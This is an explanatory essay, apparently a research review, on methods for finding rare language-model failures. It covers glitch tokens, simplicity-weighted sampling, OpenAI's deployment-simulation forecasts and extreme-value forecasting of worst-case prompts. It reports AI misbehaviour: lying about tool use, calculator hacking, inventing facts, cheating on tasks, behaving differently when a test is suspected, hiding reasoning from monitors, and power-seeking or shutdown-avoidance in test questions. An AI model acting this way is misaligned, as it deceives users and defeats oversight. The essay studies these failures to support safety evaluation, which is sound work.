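Glitch tokens are still a problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its letters. On average, the models failed at least one of these tasks on 14.88% of tokens, though this definition of a glitch token is much broader than Land and Bartolo's. They also cite reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. In one of their examples, a model described an icon library when the prompt contained "fort awesome",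 but a game about building forts when it contained "fortawesome".

Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with smaller tokens that spell exactly the same text, which fixed about 85% of the glitch tokens. The replacement doesn't change the text's description length, so the text's simplicity can't have caused these failures. The model seems to have failed because it had rarely or never seen those particular tokens.

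Glitch tokens are easy to find with one kind of simplicity-weighted sampling and very hard to find with another. Picking a token at random from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes 17 bits, so a tester can try them all. But a tester who samples prompts from the model under test will almost never draw a glitch token. Land and Bartolo explain that training pushes a token's output probability very low if it is never the right prediction. Glitch tokens therefore have among the longest codes when code length is based on the model's own probabilities. A tester would do better to draw prompts from a model with a different tokenizer.

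Some models failed on another short prompt in 2025, "Is there a seahorse emoji?" There has never been one. According to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, GPT-5 responded with a long series of wrong emojis and corrections before it reached the right answer. Claude did little better, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly. duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible explanations from the researcher Theia Vogel. Many people wrongly remember such an emoji, so the training data may contain their mistake, or the models may generalize from other sea animals that do have emojis.

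A tester could have found this failure by asking the same question about 1,000 nouns and checking the answers against the official emoji list. Instead, the question spread through Reddit and TikTok, where people were already arguing about whether the emoji had once existed. It is rare for a failure to have such a short description and also be likely to be found by people who are just curious.

### Accuracy and the probability of the answer

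The seahorse question is a perfectly ordinary sentence. What is unusual is the right answer, because a model that has seen many animal emojis will find "yes" more probable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted errors of this kind from the way developers train language models, which is to predict the next word of mostly online text. It made three predictions about tasks in which probability should be irrelevant:

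- Models do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones.
- They do worse when the right answer is an improbable text.
- They also do worse when the input is improbable, but this matters less than the probability of the answer.

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of shift-cipher messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, even though the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

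*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. On all but the easiest messages, it also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, which is rare. The numbers 12 and 13 have almost the same description length, so familiarity explains this difference better than simplicity does.

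*Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) suggests treating such errors as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which a model combines the evidence in the prompt with its expectations about which word sequences are likely. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) removed the evidence by giving small models random strings of letters and asking which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. No shift was more plausible than any other, but each model clearly chose some more often than others.

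GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, and the best current ones have little trouble with a simple cipher. More recently, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models on 80 programming problems. The top models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, the best score was 11.2%, even when the models could run their programs and correct them up to five times. Without that feedback, no model solved any problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels.

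One of these languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, so its complete rules fit in a few lines. It is much simpler to describe than Python but also much rarer. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 public GitHub projects labelled Brainfuck, compared with 684,596 for Python. However, the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and most human programmers would struggle with them too. This difficulty must explain some of the gap, which newer models may have partly closed.

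Together, these results count against the claim that simple inputs fail more often. They suggest that models are most likely to err when they assign the right answer a low probability, which can happen even with a very short prompt. For example, a model assigns the right answer a low probability when asked to repeat a username that is a glitch token, and probably also when asked to count the letters in a long row. This would explain why models can fail on very simple prompts even though they do best on familiar ones.

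### Simple patterns that hardly ever occur

Under the universal distribution, a string with a short description can't be improbable, but this isn't guaranteed for real processes. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) compares the probability of patterns with their complexity, as estimated by a compression method, for four sources: a very limited kind of computer, World Bank time series, computer-predicted shapes of RNA molecules, and random polynomial curves.

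In each case, the probability of a pattern stayed below a limit of the form

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a · K̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants for that source. Complicated patterns were always improbable. But many simple patterns were also improbable, with probabilities far below the limit.

Most of the total probability still belonged to patterns close to the limit. Alaskandarani and Dingle drew pairs of patterns at random from a source and guessed that the simpler one was more probable. They were right 78% to 82% of the time. When they instead chose pairs from the list of all observed patterns, with each pattern equally likely to be chosen, they were right 63% to 80% of the time. Simplicity therefore predicts what usually happens better than it predicts whether a particular simple pattern will ever occur.

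Alaskandarani and Dingle attribute this to real processes being less powerful than a universal computer. A universal computer can run the short program for any simple pattern, but a folding molecule may have no easy way to produce that pattern, and it can't produce some simple patterns at all. People typing prompts are presumably limited in a similar way. They often ask about emojis but rarely type 400 letters separated by section signs. A sampler built from a small grammar also misses simple prompts that its grammar can't express.

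### Intelligence tests weighted by simplicity

Researchers have proposed simplicity weighting for evaluating AI before, though to measure ability. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ), summed over all environments μ,

where V(μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. An environment might be a game, a maze or a sequence to predict.

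Like the universal distribution, this score cannot be calculated exactly. It also depends heavily on a few very simple environments, since one with a 10-bit description counts as much as 1,024 with 20-bit descriptions. The reference language determines which environments have short descriptions.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a more practical test in 2010. It was meant to work for people, animals and machines, adapt to the subject's level, and give a rough score if stopped early. Insa Cabrera (2010), in *Una arquitectura para la evaluación de sistemas inteligentes*, built a prototype that could generate environments at random, but noted that not every random environment is useful for measuring intelligence. For example, if every action earns the same reward, good and bad agents score the same. A tester drawing random prompts has a similar problem, because most will be nonsense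 that gives the model no opportunity to do anything dangerous.

Even a perfect simplicity-weighted average may not separate good methods from bad ones very well. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) studied methods that search for the highest value of an unknown function. If all functions are equally likely, no method does better on average than trying points at random. Some methods do better under the universal distribution, but Everitt and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, no computable method does much better.

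Dominance may explain this. A short program can generate functions that are zero everywhere except at one randomly chosen point, so the universal distribution must give such functions a fixed share of its weight. No method can find that point quickly, so these functions keep the average close to the worst case, as slow inputs do in Li and Vitányi's theorem. A score determined mostly by rare hard cases is bad for ranking search methods, but it could help a tester learn whether any hard cases exist.

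### An experiment on safety failures

None of the studies in this section measured how much weight dangerous behaviour has under simplicity weighting. They mostly found miscounts, wrong translations and garbled text. Dangerous behaviour may follow a different pattern, because the right response to a dangerous request is often a stock refusal, and a model trained to give that refusal assigns it a very high probability.

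The closest experiment is probably in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers that waste computing power. Each prompt was made by drawing random numbers from a bell curve and turning them into tokens using a second language model's vocabulary.

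The worst answers are too rare to sample directly, so the method approaches them in stages. At each stage, it keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, say the top tenth, and generates variations on them. If it does this twice and 30% of the final prompts produce answers that pass the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

Eshra and colleagues found severe cases in ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 prompts per estimate. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of second model. The researchers' distribution over prompts is explicit and repeatable, but it doesn't give more weight to prompts with shorter descriptions. They also warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

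A direct test would need a failure that a program can recognize without mistakes. For instance, researchers could put a code word in a model's instructions, tell the model never to reveal it, and count any answer containing the word as a failure. Before starting, they would fix the model's random seed and publish a small prompt language, so that nobody could later adjust the language to favour a known attack.

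Researchers could then draw 10 million prompts by running random programs in this language, another 10 million from a separate language model, and 10 million from random tokens, while a red team attacked the same model. They would compare prompts of the same length and topic but different description lengths to test whether simple prompts fail more often. They would count the leaks in each sample to test whether failures carry much weight. Suppose the red team made several models leak the word, but the 10 million prompts from random programs never did. By the rule of three, leaks would then have a weight of less than about 3 in 10 million for each model, and simplicity-weighted sampling would be of little practical use for finding this failure. If prompts from the random programs caused leaks in nearly every model that the red team could break, the method would be worth testing seriously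 on more dangerous behaviour. Repeating the test with a second prompt language would show how much the result depended on the first.

An easier first step would be to calculate how improbable known attacks are, in bits. If an attack and its rewordings have a total probability of 2^(−20), about a million draws should produce one of them. At 2^(−60), it would take about 10^18 draws, so a tester would have to search for the attack deliberately.

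## What does a sample of real use reveal before a model is released?

Logs of real conversations contain prompts that no small grammar or random program would produce, and a company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations than it could grade. But the logs record only how the old model behaved, and the company needs to know how the new one will behave. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI therefore delete the old model's reply and have the new model write its own. This method, called *deployment simulation*, is probably the most direct attempt so far to learn about failures from inputs that are natural in the everyday sense, because nobody picks the prompts to cause failures.

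### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Give the conversation to the new model, in a setting as close as possible to the real product, and record its next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
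4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form and then complained about the answer. If step 1 picks the complaint, GPT-5.4 receives the question, GPT-5.2's answer and the complaint, and writes the next reply. It has to continue from another model's answer, and no user responds to its reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

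The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content or harmful treatment of vulnerable users, such as hate speech or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Copies of GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions graded only the last reply in each conversation.

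The sample left out business customers, coding agents, temporary chats, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and every conversation with an attached file. A failure that needs an attached file therefore could not appear. Dominance doesn't hold for any constant c in this case, because the test distribution never produces the input that causes the failure.

Step 5 also has a weakness because the same graders produce both the forecast and the real rate. If they never recognize a certain kind of lie, both numbers for it will be zero and the forecast will look perfect.

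### How good were the forecasts?

OpenAI already had a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which were real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well these prompts and deployment simulation predicted whether nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common from one model to the next. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

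Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change, and each tie counted as a miss. Without extremism, the sample of real use scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7, a small lead in a small sample. Still, the ties show a problem with reusing old difficult prompts. Models had stopped failing on the extremism prompts, yet extremist content was more than five times as common in GPT-5.4's real conversations as in GPT-5.2's.

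The forecasts of actual rates look good on two summary measures. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

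However, some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change since GPT-5.2. The simulation is useful only if it can predict which rates will change.

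It did this well for some behaviours and badly for others. These are the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
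| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lying about tools would become three times as common. But the forecasts in the last three rows would have misled anyone who relied on them. A company that saw the forecast for made-up facts would have thought it had halved the rate of made-up facts.

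#### The preregistered test

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a test of whether the simulation would predict failure rates better than assuming the same rates as last time. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures, then averaged the scores over all 20 behaviours. The simulation scored better on 11 behaviours but slightly worse on average. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time.

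Williams and colleagues explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes the old rate hard to beat as a prediction. The simulation had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The result for the rates that changed is encouraging, but a tester can't use the simulation only for those, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

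A second registered test compared the simulation with rate estimates based on the difficult prompts. The simulation did better on 6 of 9 kinds of content, and a result at least that good had a 4.7% probability of occurring by chance. However, the researchers had registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the simulation.

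For the forecasts Williams and colleagues made before release, the corresponding probability was 13%. It was 0.6% for the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections, though they say the 4.7% figure shouldn't count as confirmation. The simulation probably predicts real rates better than the difficult prompts do, but the pre-release forecasts, the only ones a company could have used in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4, didn't establish this.

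### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, a behaviour that OpenAI's tests had missed in an earlier model. The model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. For instance, it might type a division into the browser and present the result as a figure it had looked up. The answer can be correct, so a test that checks only answers would miss the behaviour.

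Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, in conversations with ordinary users. Williams and colleagues later took older conversations between GPT-5 and users who weren't trying to provoke anything, and replayed them with GPT-5.1. Their automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have known about it before release if it had been running the audit at the time. This is good evidence that ordinary prompts can reveal a failure that nobody has thought of, even when the model that first received them didn't have it.

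It is only one case, though, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none. But if automated audits can't recognize a kind of misbehaviour, they will miss it both before and after release, so the method may seem better at finding new failures than it is.

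Even with calculator hacking on the list, the simulation badly underestimated its rate for GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 per 100,000 replies, down from 11 for GPT-5.2, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

#### Where the error came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The ratio of the real rate to the forecast is then a product:

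real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations).

The first factor compares the same model on the same conversations, so it is close to 1 unless the replay is unrealistic. The second factor keeps the replay fixed and changes the conversations. The two errors can offset each other, for example when an unrealistic replay doubles a rate and the change in conversations halves it.

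The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies, which they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also depends on a working browser, which is harder to reproduce than plain text.

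This is fairly good news for the method, because a company can repair its own software but can't control what people ask. But the change in conversations wasn't negligible. Rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

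### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-chosen test prompt can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. *Evaluation awareness* is this recognition, and artificial tests are often easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways, and the results for real use, replayed conversations and tests for *scheming* (secretly working against the people in charge) were:

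| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% |
| The model's reasoning turns to scoring or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

The detector, another copy of GPT-5.2, read the whole conversation and classified it as real use or a test. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests came largely from people who were trying out the model's abilities or doing schoolwork.

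Suppose a model behaved well whenever this detector would call a conversation a test, and badly otherwise. It would pass practically every test for scheming and misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. Deployment simulation would expose it at once, because the model would also treat about 95% of the replayed conversations as real. A replay can work without convincing the model that it is talking to a real person, as long as it arouses suspicion about as often as real use does.

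The second row of the table depends heavily on the choice of tests. Nearly all of the 26.8% comes from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, in which GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test 44% of the time. In more than half of the 15 tests for scheming, the model never mentioned one.

The third row measures what OpenAI calls *metagaming*, reasoning that goes outside the task's scenario to consider how someone will score or monitor the model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) studies its origin by examining a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve the model's abilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it hadn't trained on any alignment tests. Metagaming also became more common in tests where the length of the model's reasoning stayed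 about the same, so the increase wasn't simply due to longer reasoning.

#### Awareness in newer models

Models' awareness of being tested has become a bigger problem since GPT-5.2. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

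A model that suspects a test may still act as it otherwise would, so these percentages don't show how far the test results are off. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic has tried to measure the cases in which awareness makes a difference. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores how strongly awareness of a test connects to something the model chose to do. The score reached the threshold in 43% of conversations with Mythos 5.2 and 36% with Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

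In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, respond when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models they studied handled these moments worse in tests than in comparable real use. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and its behavior got better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

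A small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this finding, but the two may be compatible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single task. The added line also specified what the benchmark measures, which could explain the apparent conflict. A model with that information has a better basis for working out how to pass than one that has only recognised that it is in a test.

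If models can do either better or worse in tests, a tester can't correct for their awareness of being tested by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. Replaying real conversations avoids the need for a correction, at least for chat. GPT-5.2 couldn't tell replays from real use, but stronger models might, so a company would have to repeat the comparison with each new model.

#### Reasoning that the grader can't read

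Some of the graders depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, a reply counts as presenting made-up facts as true only if the reasoning indicates that the model doesn't believe them. A model that invents a fact will pass if its reasoning doesn't indicate this disbelief, whether the prompt came from a real user or a test designer.

This may already be getting harder. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for earlier models that AISI had tested. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It is unknown how often they do anything similar in ordinary use.

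### Old public conversations

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its private logs, but an outside tester can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. The collection is now old, and its users may have avoided private subjects. About two thirds of the conversations in a large sample had only one or two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

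In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4. They graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour and used the resulting rates to forecast the rates in real use. Of these forecasts, 95% were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 replies, for example, the real rate was probably between 1 and 110.

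That range is too wide for most decisions about a single behaviour, but narrow enough to tell common failures from rare ones. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested on both sources, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models misbehaved less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

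GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at similar rates on WildChat conversations and in real use, even though people had written the WildChat prompts at least a year before the model existed. So old prompts can sometimes elicit a new failure. Here, requests for facts and figures were presumably enough, as long as the model had a browser.

Outside testers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because it is hard to tell from a confident answer alone that a model is hiding doubts.

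Estimates from WildChat were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Their errors were about 37 times as large as those for the rest. The average of 3.6 covers all six of these kinds and only two others, so a few very large errors probably account for most of that ratio. Even so, short chats from 2023 are a poor basis for estimating how often a model will mislead people about work it has done with tools over several hours.

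Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, and their ranking closely matched one from Petri, a tool that generates its own high-stakes scenarios.

### Replaying the work of agents

Even with recent logs, replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. One task may involve hundreds of actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending network requests. If the new model tries to open a file that the old one never opened, the log has no record of what the file contains. Running the new model on live systems would give it access to the file, but the model might then leak or destroy something, which is what the test is meant to prevent.

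Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. To measure realism, they showed a real continuation and a simulated one to a judge, also a language model. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart.

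As a further check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own tasks and found rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This suggests the replay is realistic, but the test is easy because the original log already contains many of the responses the tools should return. A newer model may approach the task differently, which would make the log less useful. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and comparing that prediction with GPT-5.5's actual behaviour would be a much harder test.

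### Failures the sample can't reach

A sample of 100,000 replies can miss a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies. If 1.2 billion people each made one request a week, that failure would happen 36,000 times a week. OpenAI's larger samples can detect rarer failures, but OpenAI says that in its experiments the method couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At 1.2 billion requests a week, a failure just below that limit would still happen almost 6,000 times a week.

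Kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet must be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection threshold of about 0.003% for 700,000 replies, but only 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 were available for the forecast. Under the same assumptions, the smaller sample raises the threshold to about 0.01%, or 120,000 failures a week in the same example. Calculator hacking was common enough to exceed such a threshold, but many serious failures might not be.

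The rates also don't account for how harmful each failure is, and the most harmful replies may be so rare that their measured rate is zero for every model. The forecasts are therefore most useful for failures that are harmful because they are frequent, such as lying about tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation as one of several methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

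A larger sample would eventually include rare failures, provided that old conversations can trigger them. Williams and colleagues suggest that testers could find them sooner by oversampling the conversations most likely to cause problems and then correcting the estimated failure rate. They warn that even this won't be enough if a new ability creates a danger that old prompts don't trigger. For example, people who had never used a model that could control their computer would have had little reason to ask for the things that make such a model dangerous.

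## Can failures too rare to appear in a sample be predicted?

A test sample that contains no failures may still contain prompts that sometimes cause them. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt 1% of the time, and another does so one time in a billion. A tester who samples one answer from each will almost certainly see no failures. After 1,000 answers from each, the first model will have failed about ten times and the second not at all. The two models differ in the prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues use this probability to forecast how bad the worst prompts outside the sample will be.

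Near misses, where a model answers safely but could have answered harmfully, are common, at least in small models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five open models trained to refuse such questions. When the models always picked the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen2.5-7B to 64%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of questions answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

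Some of these may be the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions even if the model never failed. The grader's error rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers must be well below that, since that model's figure is only 17.9%.

### Extending a line through the near misses

Write p for a prompt's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

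score = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so extending a trend in the scores can't produce an impossible forecast such as 120%.

Let S be the share of prompts that score above a given value, which statisticians call the survival probability. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test sample, plots log S against the score, and fits a straight line:

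log S = a · score + b.

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores.

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially:

S ≈ e^(−(score − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants.

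Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope −1/β. Jones and colleagues expected this shape partly by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. A particular set of prompts may not follow the analogy.

To forecast the worst of n prompts, the method finds the score that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. There S = 1/n, so log S = −log n, and the line becomes

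−log n = a · score + b.

Solving for the score gives

score = −(log n + b)/a.

In the published formula, b has the wrong sign.

In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest score marks the top 1% and the highest marks the top 0.1%. If the elicitation probabilities there are 1.1% and 6.6%, the scores are −1.5 and −1.0. The line through these points has a ≈ −4.6 and b ≈ −11.5, so the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in n. For n = 100,000, log n is about 11.5, which gives a score of 0 and a p of e^(−1), or 37%.

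| Prompts (n) | Score that 1 in n exceeds | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 4.48 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 2.72 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 1.65 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 1.00 | 37% |

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by about 0.61, so −log p follows a power law in n.

The tester has seen no prompt that fails more than 6.6% of the time, but can predict that the worst of 100,000 will fail more than a third of the time. This prediction depends heavily on a few prompts. A line through the same two ranks would give 26% instead of 37% if the highest failure probability in the sample had been 5%, and 54% if it had been 10%.

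### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous questions about chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

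Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt would have taken a great deal of compute, so most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model to calculate. This shortcut misses answers that give the same information in different words.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, their average error was 1.7, a factor of about 50. A log-normal fit had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine the shape of the tail. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

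The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Even a tester who knew the exact score that 1 in n prompts exceeds would underestimate the worst of n prompts 63% of the time, because that is how often at least one of them scores higher. So a rate of 34% suggests that the forecasts tend to be too high, which is safer than too low.

The method did better at forecasting how many prompts would have a p above some threshold, such as 50%, when none in the sample did. For this test, the researchers used the probability of a single revealing keyword. The method's forecasts were off by a factor of 6 or 7 on average, while the log-normal fit was off by a factor of at least 2,000.

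They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets a single answer. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce one. For example, 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal fit.

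In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for keywords. The method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

#### Power-seeking behaviour

The prompts used to forecast power-seeking were closer to natural inputs because they weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, help it avoid being shut down, or move its weights or other important information elsewhere.

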